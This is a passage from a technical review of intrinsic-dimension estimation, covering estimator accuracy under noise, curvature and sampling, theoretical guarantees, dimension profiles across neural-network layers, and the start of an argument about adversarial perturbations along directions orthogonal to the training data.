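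| Normal-bundle method | Local | Noise level; number of vectors K; rank threshold | About 4D network evaluations and a large matrix decomposition per point | Codimension at x, which gives d by subtraction from D |
| FLIPD | Local | Noise level; network architecture | One trained diffusion model, then a few evaluations per point | d at x, from the same slope as LIDL at a single noise level |

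## How far the estimates can be trusted

Most of these methods assume that a point's neighbours fill a small, flat, noise-free region evenly. When the assumption fails, the estimate is biased, and repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the bias. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux drew 2,000 points evenly from a 20-dimensional sphere and repeated this 100 times. The TwoNN estimates averaged 16.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so their average was more than six standard deviations below the true value of 20.

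### Too few points

The gap between neighbours shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of points and d is the intrinsic dimension. Halving the gap therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many points, which is twice as many on a curve, four times as many on a surface and about a million times as many when d is 20. With d at 20, eight times as much data brings neighbours only 10% closer.

In high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbour is fairly far away. On a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 1, two random points typically lie about 1.41 apart, and with 2,000 points the nearest neighbour is still about 0.8 away. The number of points within a distance r grows like r²⁰ only when r is much smaller than the sphere's radius. At 0.8, the sphere's curvature slows the growth to roughly r¹⁷. This slower growth accounts for nearly all of TwoNN's error.

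TwoNN measures the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's, which also becomes less informative as the dimension d rises. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 when d is 2, 1.035 when d is 20 and 1.0014 when d is 500. If a disturbance raises the median by 0.001, the estimate falls by less than 0.01 when d is 2 and by about 0.5 when d is 20, but it falls from 500 to about 290 when d is 500.

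Binnie and colleagues make a related point using the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions. By the formula they quote, 10,000 points from a space of any dimension can be mapped into about 295 dimensions without changing the distance between any two by more than half. Unless the sample is enormous, high dimensions can therefore be detected only from small differences between distances.

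### Edges, curvature and uneven density

Points near the edge of the data lower the estimate, because a ball around such a point gains fewer points as it expands past the edge than a full ball would. The outermost tenth of the radius holds 19% of a disc's area but 88% of a 20-dimensional ball's volume, so in high dimensions almost every point is near the edge.

Edges explain little of the error here, although researchers often blame them for underestimates. TwoNN averaged 16.2 on a solid 20-dimensional ball and 16.7 on the sphere, which has no edge. Binnie and colleagues also point out that the crowding of points near the edge depends on the shape. On a hollow tube with a spherical cross-section, for example, the share of points near the two ends is the same whatever the dimension.

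Curvature can bias an estimate in either direction. Local PCA can overestimate the dimension when the data curve within a neighbourhood. For 500 points on a one-dimensional helix, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux obtained an estimate of 2.75. With 2,000 points, the neighbourhoods were small enough to look straight, and the estimate was 1.00. Binnie and colleagues compared a six-dimensional sphere with SO(4), the set of rotations of four-dimensional space, which also has dimension 6. As they enlarged the neighbourhoods, the maximum-likelihood estimates settled below 6 on the sphere and above 6 on SO(4). A correction that raised every estimate would therefore make some of them less accurate.

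A manifold's curvature affects the estimates only in relation to the gaps between the points. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux varied the radius of a sphere from 0.01 to 100, and the results from their eight estimators didn't change much. Shrinking the sphere also brings the points closer together, so each neighbourhood covers the same share of the surface.

Uneven density distorted the estimates most in these tests. When the 20-dimensional sphere was sampled again with most of the points concentrated in part of it, the average TwoNN estimate fell from 16.7 to 6.4, and the local PCA estimate from 19.7 to 6.4. A 10-dimensional sphere sampled in the same way also gave 6.4 with both methods, so neither method distinguished 10 dimensions from 20. In sparse regions, a point's nearest neighbours can be far away, and the few most distant ones dominate the variance. CA-PCA, a version of local PCA adjusted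 for curvature, performed best, but it still gave only 11.4 for the 20-dimensional sphere.

### Noise and the choice of scale

More data can make the estimates worse, because it brings neighbours closer together and estimates approach D at distances smaller than the noise. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all three coordinates of the helix. TwoNN gave a dimension of 2.8 with 500 points and 3.0 with 2,000, compared with 1.0 for the clean data.

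Noise can also offset an underestimate, which makes the result look more accurate. With 500 points on the 20-dimensional sphere, noise raised the TwoNN estimate from 15.9 to 20.8. With 2,000 noisy points, the estimate was 22.7, further from the true value of 20.

Larger neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise but include more curvature and more variation in density. If the manifold bends sharply at a scale close to that of the noise, no neighbourhood size works well. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call this the noise–curvature dilemma. Some researchers therefore report an "effective dimension" at a stated scale instead of the true dimension, but they have not agreed on a definition.

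The number of neighbours, K, affects the estimate even on clean data. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux varied K from 5 to 750 for 1,000 points on a 5-dimensional sphere. Local PCA estimates rose with K, Levina–Bickel estimates fell, and both were fairly stable for K between 20 and 50. They therefore propose computing estimates for a series of K values and finding the three consecutive ones that agree best. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. With K chosen this way, the Levina–Bickel estimate for 2,000 points on a 20-dimensional sphere was 15.1.

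### Two benchmark surveys

Binnie and colleagues compared 13 estimators on 24 artificial manifolds from a common benchmark. The manifolds have between 1 and 70 dimensions and lie in spaces of 3 to 96 dimensions. Each sample contained 625, 1,250, 2,500 or 5,000 points. The researchers scored every estimator twice, once with the best settings for each manifold and once with a single setting that did well on most of them. For many estimators the two scores differed greatly, because settings that suited one manifold often failed on another.

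Local PCA seemed to give the right dimension every time when its threshold was tuned separately for each manifold. With one setting for all of them, its average error at 2,500 points was 23%, according to the survey figures that Ong and colleagues reproduce. Under the same conditions, the best methods were Gride and TwoNN, both at 11%. The conical dimension, which is based on the smallest flat subspace that makes an angle of less than 45 degrees with the direction to every neighbour, was the worst at 46%. FisherS, which is based on how easily a flat boundary separates one point from the rest, was off by 42%.

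These percentages are averages over very different manifolds. A 10% error is 0.1 dimensions for the helix and 7 for the 70-dimensional cube. Binnie and colleagues found that most estimators work well up to about six dimensions but poorly beyond that. DANCo and ESS were the exceptions. ESS compares the volumes of simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts) formed by neighbouring points with the volumes expected in each dimension. No estimator worked consistently well on the strongly curved or unevenly sampled manifolds. More data helped only modestly, with TwoNN's average error falling from 13.5% to 10.2% as the sample grew from 625 to 5,000 points.

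Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on 18 manifolds with dimensions from 1 to 20, using 500 or 2,000 points and 100 repetitions. On clean, evenly sampled data with 2,000 points, CA-PCA was nearly exact and local PCA came close. TwoNN was accurate up to about five dimensions but gave estimates that were too low beyond that, while DANCo did well at 20 dimensions. They put Levina–Bickel, TLE, the manifold-adaptive estimator and a method based on the Wasserstein distance in the bottom tier. When they added noise, the leading methods lost the most accuracy.

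The surveys agree about TwoNN and DANCo but give different impressions of local PCA. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux fixed its threshold at 5% of the largest eigenvalue, which suits manifolds in at most 40 ambient dimensions. Their results suggest that local PCA with this threshold does not work as well on real data.

### Real images

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux also ran their estimators on three real data sets. One contains 698 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images of a sculpted face. Its dimension should be 3, because only the lighting and two coordinates of the camera's position vary. The others are 6,742 handwritten 1s from MNIST and 6,240 recordings of spoken letters.

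The table shows these results alongside those for artificial data. The second column gives the average error on the 24 benchmark manifolds at 2,500 points, and the next two columns give average estimates for 2,000 clean points on the 20-dimensional sphere. A dash means the benchmark did not include the method.

| Estimator | Benchmark error | Sphere, even | Sphere, uneven | Faces | Digit 1 | Spoken letters |
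|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or expected value | 0% | 20 | 20 | 3 | 8–11 | 16–22 |
| TwoNN | 11.0% | 16.7 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 9.1 |
| DANCo | 12.6% | 20.0 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| Levina–Bickel | 16.0% | 15.1 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| TLE | 20.6% | 15.1 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| Manifold-adaptive | – | 14.6 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 13.6 |
| Wasserstein | – | 15.5 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
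| Local PCA | 23.1% | 19.7 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 15.4 | 34.4 |
| CA-PCA | – | 20.2 | 11.4 | 25.7 | 84.7 | 54.2 |

CA-PCA, the most accurate method on the evenly sampled sphere, gave the highest estimates on all three real data sets. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, many tiny eigenvalues add up and distort the estimates from both PCA methods. Without those two methods, the range of estimates narrows to 3.5–5.9 for the faces and 7.9–13.0 for the digits.

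DANCo appears to do best because its three estimates are all close to the expected values, but these come from earlier studies that modified the method. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran the original version, it often returned values close to the ambient dimension. Only the faces have a known intrinsic dimension. The expected values for digits and speech are earlier estimates, so matching them is weak evidence of accuracy.

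Ong and colleagues checked the digit estimates differently, using autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a code of a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They varied the length of the code. The reconstruction error was about a fifth higher when the length matched the TwoNN estimate than when it matched the estimate from their own method, L2N2. Lengthening the code beyond the L2N2 estimate brought no improvement. This suggests that TwoNN's estimate is too low for digits, but the test is biased upward. For example, a continuous code for a circle needs two numbers, although the circle's dimension is 1.

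How much these errors matter depends on how the estimate is used. If the dimension of a collection of 32 by 32 colour images were 40 instead of 20, its codimension would be 3,032 instead of 3,052, a change of less than 1%. An argument that only needs a large codimension can still hold despite such an error. The error would probably invalidate the result of a formula with the dimension d in an exponent, or a comparison between two data sets that differ in density or noise.

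### Exponentially easy and exponentially hard

The claim that the chance of estimating the wrong dimension falls exponentially as the sample grows seems to conflict with the claim that the sample must grow exponentially with d.

The first comes from Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2016), in *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold*. They studied the minimax risk, which here is the probability that the best possible method names the wrong dimension on the least favourable manifold. Their upper bound for n points in D ambient dimensions is

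Cⁿ · max(1, τ^(−D(D−1)n)) · n^(−n/(D−1))

where τ is a lower limit on the manifold's reach and C is a constant that depends on D and on limits on the manifold's size and density. The proof uses the length of the shortest route through all the points, which grows more slowly with n when the dimension is low. Because of the last factor, the bound eventually falls even faster than exponentially.

The guarantee may require a very large sample. A probability bound above 1 is uninformative, and this one drops below 1 only when n exceeds the (D − 1)th power of C · max(1, τ^(−D(D−1))). If τ is at least 1 and C is 2, the threshold is 512 points when D is 10, but 2³⁰⁷¹ points for small colour images (D = 3,072). Reducing the reach τ from 1 to 1/2 also raises the threshold sharply, to about 10²⁴⁴ points when D is 10 and C is 1. These values of C are only illustrations, and a method may work well with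 far fewer points than the bound requires. But the constants in the bound still contain exponential growth with dimension.

Kim and colleagues also assume no noise. They note that an earlier result by Koltchinskii, which allows noise in all D directions, gives a slower, merely exponential decline.

TwoNN shows how both statements can be true. If its formula for the distance ratios held exactly, its estimate from n points would have a standard error of about d/√n. Rounding to the correct whole number 95% of the time would then take about 15d² points, or roughly 6,000 when d is 20, and the chance of an error would fall roughly like e^(−n/(8d²)). The exponential growth in the number of points needed comes from making the formula hold, since neighbours must be close together compared with the reach, and each halving of the distance between them takes 2ᵈ times as many points.

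Binnie and colleagues see only weak grounds for Rozza and colleagues' claim that the number of neighbours per point must grow exponentially with d, because the argument relies on how rarely a point falls near the centre of a ball, and estimators centre each ball on a data point. Binnie and colleagues do agree that many data sets need a large total sample, so that neighbourhoods do not reach the edge of the data.

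Recovering a manifold is harder than estimating its dimension d, because rounding to a whole number removes small errors in d but can't correct errors in the manifold's shape. This is why the estimation error in the theorem from *Minimax Manifold Estimation* (Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues, 2010) shrinks so slowly as the sample grows when d is large.

### What the newest guarantees cover

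Ong and colleagues call L2N2 universal because its convergence does not depend on the density. On the 24 benchmark manifolds, its average error at 2,500 points was 10.0%, compared with 11.0% for TwoNN, and unlike its competitors it had not been tuned on the benchmark. For spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions, its estimates stayed close to the true value, while TwoNN and Gride underestimated it more as the dimension rose.

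The theorem applies in the limit of infinite data and gives no error bound for a finite sample. For 2,000 points from a 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the limiting formula would give about 17.8. The fitted constants correct this underestimate, but they depend on which dimensions the simulated data include. Ong and colleagues used dimensions 1 to 20 for the benchmark and 10 to 40 for most of the real data, so the user needs a rough idea of the dimension beforehand. Even with 500,000 points, the average benchmark error was 6.4%.

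Universality doesn't help with noise either, because noise in every coordinate makes the distribution fill the ambient space, and the correct limit is then the ambient dimension D. Ong and colleagues report that, with slight noise (0.01) on a 6-dimensional sphere, L2N2 estimated 6.2 and TwoNN 8.6. That comparison is doubtful because both methods use the same distance ratios and the noise is tiny next to the gaps between the points. The TwoNN figure seems to come from the earlier survey and probably reflects stronger noise.

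*Manifold Hypothesis* (Choi, 2026) gives a procedure for certifying from noisy data that the true support lies near a smooth manifold, rather than for estimating a dimension. The procedure requires at least two noisy measurements of every sampled point, which it uses to work out the size of the noise. It then proposes an explicit manifold, called a witness, and checks that the support lies within a stated distance of it. If a check fails, it issues no certificate. The probability of a false certificate stays below a chosen limit, provided that the user supplies a valid lower bound on how much probability lies near each point of the support, which finite data cannot verify.

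A certificate shows that a smooth manifold lies near the data, but the manifold's dimension need not be the true one. For example, a thin ring has dimension 2, but certifying a circle, which has dimension 1, would be correct because the circle runs close to all of the ring. Choi also proves that no finite sample can establish the exact shape. For instance, if a straight segment of length 0.001 is attached to a circle of radius 1, 1,000 points drawn uniformly at random from the combined shape have an 85% chance of all missing the segment.

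Choi proves that some estimators recover the true dimension, but only under strong conditions. If the noise stays the same and the number of repeated measurements is fixed, one of these estimators converges to D as the neighbourhoods shrink. Another has a finite-sample guarantee whose constants include the factor 4ᵈ · 3^(d−1). With ten coordinates, 95% confidence and the most favourable density, the guarantee requires more than 16 million points in a single neighbourhood for a curve and more than 300 billion for a surface. Choi describes the constants as deliberately conservative, and the estimator may work with far fewer points. Most photograph collections contain only one image of each scene, so they have no repeated measurements.

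### Reporting an estimate

No guarantee currently covers a typical image data set, so a published estimate needs supporting checks. The procedure below checks for the main sources of error.

1. State whether the estimate concerns the data, their representations or the inputs that a network accepts. Give the ambient dimension, the number of points, any rescaling and all the estimator's settings.
2. Use several estimators that rely on different properties. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux recommend TwoNN and CA-PCA, with DANCo as a third opinion when they disagree. Since CA-PCA did so badly on real images, a method that uses more distant neighbours, such as Gride, is a sensible addition. Report the whole range, not just the most convenient value.
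3. Plot the estimate against the neighbourhood size. If there is a plateau, report the distances it covers. If there isn't, give the dimension at a stated scale.
4. Repeat the estimate on random subsamples of several sizes. If it keeps changing as the sample grows, the full data set has not settled the question either. A steady rise may come from noise or from too few points.
5. Run the same estimators on artificial data of known dimension, with the same number of points and similar noise and unevenness. If 20-dimensional controls give 16, then an estimate of 16 for the real data is compatible with 20. Use more than one shape, since a correction that works on spheres can fail on rotations. For photographs, images from a generator with a known number of inputs make more realistic controls, and Pope and colleagues used such images to validate their estimates.

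## What estimates taken inside neural networks measure

Researchers can estimate the dimension of a data set's representations at each layer of a neural network. The estimates usually rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones, and several accounts of how networks process images and text rely on this pattern. But Schulte and Rügamer proved in 2026 that, in nearly all common types of network, the true dimension of the representations cannot rise from one layer to the next.

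### The rise and fall across layers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues found that the estimated dimension rises and then falls through the layers of image classifiers. They took about 500 photographs from each of the seven largest ImageNet categories, passed them through 14 trained networks and applied TwoNN to each category's representations. In the VGG and ResNet families, the average estimate peaked at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network and fell to around ten by the output.

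The hump comes from training, not from the widths of the layers. VGG-16's profile was flat when its weights were random, and in the trained version the estimate kept rising after the number of activations per layer had begun to fall. The height of the hump is less certain. TwoNN underestimates high dimensions, so Ansuini and colleagues treat any value above about 20 as a lower bound.

Language models have a similar profile. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. They fed each model 20-token sequences from three collections of text, kept the last token's representation, and ran Gride on 10,000 sequences at a time. The estimates were of the order of ten. In four of the models, a phase of higher dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly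 over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) applied TwoNN to six smaller models with 768 to 2,048 activations per layer. The peak estimates all fell between 19.2 and 22.1, which is 1–3% of the ambient dimension. The range may be this narrow partly because the samples were small. With only about 1,800 vectors per layer, TwoNN probably underestimates dimensions this high, and by more as the dimension increases, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

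Some models have a second peak in intrinsic dimension. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a peak in the middle layers of all six models they tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the six (OLMo, Pythia and Qwen) had another peak near the last layer. In earlier work, Cheng and colleagues also saw a later peak, which was usually smaller.

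### The peak as a phase of abstraction

Researchers usually interpret the peak as marking the layers where a language model first forms an abstract representation of the text. Cheng and colleagues tested this with probes, small classifiers that predict a particular property from a layer's representations. Probes for sentence length became less accurate through the peak. Probes for swapped words or an out-of-place noun or verb reached their best accuracy, or nearly their best, within the peak. Simple classifiers for sentiment and toxicity also stopped improving there.

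Further results connect the peak to language processing. The peak grew as Pythia trained, and it nearly vanished when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the text. Shuffling preserves how often each token occurs, so token frequencies alone can't explain the peak. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that the layers with higher estimated dimension tended to be the ones whose representations best predicted people's brain responses to language.

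Models whose peak started earlier also tended to predict the next token better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the prediction error was 0.65, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only 15 data points, three for each of five models.

Abstraction may not require a high dimension. In image classifiers, the estimates are low in the final layers, which separate the categories best. Cheng and colleagues point out that Valeriani and colleagues, who studied image and protein models in 2023, found that the crucial semantic information emerged while the estimated dimension fell. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method partly explain the conflict, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged the representations of all the tokens. The probes show that information about grammar and meaning becomes easy to read out in certain layers of language models, but not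 that a rise in dimension makes this possible. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that constrain the dimension directly.

### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer's proof uses a limit on how much a layer can stretch distances. A function is Lipschitz if, for some number L, it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. Matrix multiplication, convolution, pooling, the usual activation functions and normalisation all have this property. Composing two Lipschitz functions gives another, whose L is at most the product of the original two, so a network built from these parts is Lipschitz.

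The rest of the proof follows from the definition of pointwise dimension. Let P(r) be the probability that a random input to the layer lies within distance r of a point x, and let Q(r) be the probability that the layer's output lies within distance r of f(x).

1. Every point within r of x ends up within Lr of f(x). Therefore Q(Lr) is at least as large as P(r).
2. Take the logarithm of both sides and divide by log(Lr). For small r this is a negative number, so the inequality reverses:

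log Q(Lr) / log(Lr) ≤ log P(r) / (log r + log L)

3. As r goes to zero, log r goes to minus infinity and the fixed number log L stops mattering. The left side becomes the dimension after the layer, and the right side becomes the dimension before it.

The dimension after the layer is therefore at most the dimension before it. A layer can lower the dimension, for example by projecting a surface onto a line, but a Lipschitz layer can't turn a line into a surface. Some continuous curves pass through every point of a square, but they stretch very short distances by arbitrarily large factors, which a Lipschitz function can't do.

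The result also holds for a union of manifolds, because pointwise dimension depends only on a point's immediate surroundings. Mixing image categories therefore can't explain the rise. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension separately for each of seven ImageNet categories, the estimates still rose.

For language models, their argument is even simpler. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, form a finite set. Prompts of finite length can be listed one by one, and so can the representations they produce. Any representation that occurs has some positive probability c. The probability P(r) of a ball of radius r around it is at least c however small r becomes, so log P(r)/log r goes to zero as r shrinks. The true dimension is therefore zero at every layer, so the estimates of 10 or 20 must describe something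 else.

### Apparent dimension at finite distances

The proof has exceptions, but they don't explain the rise. Standard self-attention, which lets a language model combine information from different tokens, is not Lipschitz over all possible inputs because the amount it can stretch distances grows without limit as the inputs grow. Schulte and Rügamer note that it is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs. Real inputs are bounded, since pixel values have a maximum and a vocabulary contains finitely many vectors. The proof also requires only that stretching be limited near each point.

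A more important limitation is that the proof concerns distances that shrink to zero, while every estimator works with the distances between data points. At those distances, the apparent dimension can rise even though the true dimension doesn't.

If 100 points are scattered over a strip of paper 1 metre long and 1 millimetre wide, neighbouring points are typically several millimetres apart. The strip's width hardly affects the distances between them, so TwoNN gives about 1. If a layer then stretches the width by a factor of 1,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension was 2 all along, and the layer is Lipschitz with L equal to 1,000. For TwoNN to give about 2 before the stretch, neighbouring points would need to be much less than 1 millimetre apart. A typical gap of a tenth of a millimetre would take about 100,000 points, and with 20 narrow directions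 instead of one, no realistic sample would be large enough.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) uses a similar example, in which multiplying one coordinate by a large factor makes a higher-dimensional manifold appear one-dimensional. It attributes the rise in estimates near the input to the finite number of data points.

Folding can push the estimate above the true dimension. Suppose a network folds a line back and forth 100 times until it covers a square in closely spaced rows. A hundred random points on the line are then scattered much as if they had been drawn from the whole square, so the estimate is about 2, although the true dimension is still 1.

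If the peak of 100 to 120 in the image results is a lower bound on the true dimension at that layer, then the proof implies that the photographs themselves have at least 100 dimensions. But the ImageNet estimate mentioned earlier is only 25 to 40. Either that estimate misses many narrow directions that the early layers widen, or folding inflates the peak.

The dimension of zero for text also describes the limit as distances shrink to zero. The numbers from 0 to 1 with three decimal places form a finite set of dimension zero, but at distances well above 0.001 they are indistinguishable from a line. Digital images also form a finite set, but Schulte and Rügamer exempt them because it makes sense to blend one image smoothly into another, and the pixel values approximate a continuous pattern of light. There is no similar continuum between two words. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends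 on where the data came from, and the estimators use only the data points.

The proof therefore rules out reading the estimates as true dimensions, even approximately or up to a constant bias, but it doesn't make them meaningless. Ansuini and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both wrote that the dimension of real data depends on the scale, and checked that their estimates were fairly stable over a range of scales. Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator's values should at least never rise across Lipschitz layers. That is sensible for an estimator of true dimension, but an estimator that correctly described the strip at a scale of 1 centimetre would fail this requirement.

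### Neighbour distances, norms and entropy

To find out what produces the pattern, Schulte and Rügamer also ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through three language models and measured the distance from each representation to its 1st, 2nd, 4th and further neighbours, up to the 64th. In the early layers, all these distances grew by similar amounts. Since TwoNN and Gride use only the ratio of two distances, adding the same amount to both raises the estimate. Suppose the median point's first two neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.1. The one-point version of TwoNN then gives a dimension of 7.3. If both distances grow by one unit, to 2.0 and 2.1, the estimate rises to 14.2. In the later layers, the distances to the more remote neighbours grew slightly faster, which lowered the estimates.

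In these models, the norms of the representations (their distances from the origin) grew in much the same way as the neighbour distances. The typical angle between two representations hardly changed, and the number of activations can't explain the growing distances because it is 4,096 at every layer. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the models move different prompts into different regions of the space as they add information about each prompt's context.

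The rise depends on whether the representations spread out more in some directions than in others. Growing norms are not enough to explain it, because doubling the length of every vector leaves the distance ratios unchanged. In the convolutional image networks, the estimates rose at first even though the norms tended to shrink with depth.

To measure this, Schulte and Rügamer used the von Neumann entropy. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the total variance that lie along each of the perpendicular directions found by principal component analysis. The entropy is

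S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If d directions share the variance equally, S equals log d. If nearly all the variance lies in one direction, S is close to zero. For the eigenvalues 10, 8, 1, 0.4 and 0.1 from the earlier example, S is 0.97, which corresponds to 2.6 equal directions. This is close to their participation ratio of 2.3.

Across the layers of language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks, the entropy rose and fell much like the estimated dimension. Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose that the estimates reflect how the variance spreads over linear directions, with more directions involved in the early layers and fewer in the later ones. The strip of paper fits this account, since stretching it widthwise raises both the entropy and the TwoNN estimate.

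But entropy can't be the whole explanation. Ansuini and colleagues compared representations from the last hidden layer of VGG-16 with artificial Gaussian data that had the same covariances, and therefore the same eigenvalues and entropy. TwoNN gave about 18 for the real representations and roughly a hundred times more for the artificial data. As the sample grew, the estimate for the real representations also stayed stable, while the estimate for the artificial data kept rising. The real representations must therefore have a curved or clustered structure that the eigenvalues don't capture and that strongly affects the TwoNN estimate.

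Another of their results supports the same conclusion. In VGG-16, the number of linear directions needed to cover 90% of the variance followed a similar profile before and after training, whereas the TwoNN profile changed from flat to humped. However, the number of directions is a cruder measure than entropy, and Schulte and Rügamer compared entropy with the estimates only in trained networks. Repeating their comparison in networks with random weights would be a good test of their proposal.

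### Local and global regimes

The meaning of an estimate that describes geometry at a certain scale depends on which points are neighbours at that scale. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, studied this in eight language models. They cut off each Wikipedia passage at a noun and took the representation of that noun. Every data set contained 10,000 passages, but the number of different nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000.

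Representations of the same word in different contexts tend to form a cluster. With N passages and n nouns, each cluster contains N/n points. Gride compares the distance to a point's k-th neighbour with the distance to its (k/2)-th. If k is smaller than the cluster, both neighbours are usually the same word, and the estimate describes how the contexts of one word vary. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. If k/2 is at least as large as the cluster, both neighbours must be different words, and the estimate describes how the model arranges words relative to each other. This is the global regime. The change begins when

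n = N/k

With 10,000 passages and k set to 128, that is about 78 nouns. The formula has no fitted constants and predicted the change in all eight models.

The regime can change which group of words has the higher estimate. In a sample of ordinary text, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. The sample contained over 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 prepositions. At k = 128, the average preposition had about 230 passages and was in the local regime, while the average noun had about four and was in the global regime. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher estimates.

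Comparing layers can cause the same problem, because the clusters change with depth. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a word's closest neighbours were the same word. By the last layers, the share had fallen to 0.2–0.4 in the data sets with many nouns. An estimate with a fixed k can therefore measure contexts in one layer and vocabulary in another. In data sets close to the transition, this produced a sharp second peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues regard as an artefact. They consider the peak in the middle layers genuine because it appeared in both regimes.

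The late peaks that Cheng et al. and Baroni et al. found in ordinary text could have the same cause, but nobody has shown this. Ordinary text contains both very common and very rare words, so a single estimate probably mixes the two regimes.

### Token embeddings are not a smooth manifold

A single dimension seems to describe token embeddings poorly, even before the first layer. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They measured the apparent dimension at each token as the slope of log neighbour count against log radius, as in the correlation dimension. On a gently curved manifold, this slope should stay the same as the radius grows, so a statistically significant change is evidence against such a manifold.

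They also tested a more permissive model, called a fibre bundle, which allows a manifold to have additional narrow directions. The strip of paper is an example, with a slope of 2 at distances below its width and 1 at larger distances. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall but not rise as the radius grows. All four language models failed the manifold test at some tokens, and all except Pythia also failed the fibre-bundle test. A failure doesn't prove that the surface has a break, because very sharp curvature can produce the same result.

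Schulte and Rügamer's argument implies that these token embeddings have a true dimension of zero, since they are a finite set. This is compatible with Robinson and colleagues' finding that the apparent dimension changes with both the token and the distance, because they measured slopes at distances large enough to include other tokens.

They also prove that, under certain conditions on the dimension and the length of the text, irregularities in the embeddings persist into the output of a generic transformer, the type of network behind these models. They therefore expect a prompt that contains an irregular token to get less stable responses than a prompt with the same meaning but no irregular token. Because "generic" allows for exceptions, a particular trained model could be one.

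Mabrok accepts the result for the embeddings but argues that the representations from the first layer onwards lie on a smooth manifold. Part of the evidence is that TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator agree fairly well from that layer on. But both use ratios of neighbour distances, so they share many errors. The claim also has little content without a limit on how sharply the manifold may bend.

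### Comparing inputs at the same layer

The estimates are most useful for comparing two sets of inputs at the same layer and scale. Such a comparison doesn't require the true dimension to rise with depth, so Schulte and Rügamer's proof doesn't count against it.

Baroni and colleagues compared sentences such as "Quinn is rejoicing and the driver is faltering" with versions that replace "and" with "that", which nests one clause inside another. The paired sentences have the same length and end with the same verb, drawn from a list of 65, so each set of 10,000 sentences has about 150 examples per verb. TwoNN uses only two neighbours, so both sets are probably in the local regime, where the estimate describes how the context of one verb varies.

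With four clauses, the nested sentences had higher estimates in all six models. The difference usually appeared at the middle-layer peak or just before it, and lasted through the later layers. It was weaker with three clauses and slight or absent with two. Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. The prediction tended to change more often for nested sentences, especially around the peak in four of the six models. This intervention is better evidence than the probes that the peak layers matter for grammar. It doesn't show that the dimension itself has any effect, because removing a layer removes everything the layer does.

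Comparisons between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs are rarely this well controlled, because unfamiliar text may differ in length, vocabulary and subject at once. Osman and colleagues point out that specialised technical text may form tighter clusters than general text, which could put the two in different regimes even with the same number of words and passages. No simple formula predicts when clustering will change the regime, as one does for vocabulary.

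## Why training leaves directions off the data unconstrained

One argument linking intrinsic dimension to off-distribution behaviour requires only that the data have a large codimension. Training data that vary in only a few directions give a model almost no information about the others. The model still has weights for those directions, and an attacker can exploit them.

### A linear classifier

Suppose 32 by 32 colour photographs of cats and dogs, each a list of D = 3,072 values between 0 and 1, all lie in a flat 20-dimensional subspace. A linear classifier multiplies each value in a photograph x by a weight and adds the results, so its output is f(x) = w · x. It labels the photograph "dog" if the output is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The weights start as random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/D, which keeps the initial output from growing with the size of the image.

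Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of training images to the weights:

w ← w + η · (g₁y₁x₁ + g₂y₂x₂ + …)

Here η is the step size, yᵢ is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and gᵢ is a positive number that shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident about image i. Every image lies in the subspace, so every update does too, and training changes only the part of w within the subspace. The perpendicular part, w⊥, keeps its random starting value. It has no effect on the output for images in the subspace, so testing the classifier on new photographs from the same source would not detect it.

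Now take a dog photograph with an output of 1 and add a change z perpendicular to the subspace. The output changes by w⊥ · z, and a very small z is enough to bring it to zero:

1. The subspace takes up only 20 of the 3,072 directions, so each coordinate of w⊥ still has a standard deviation of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018.
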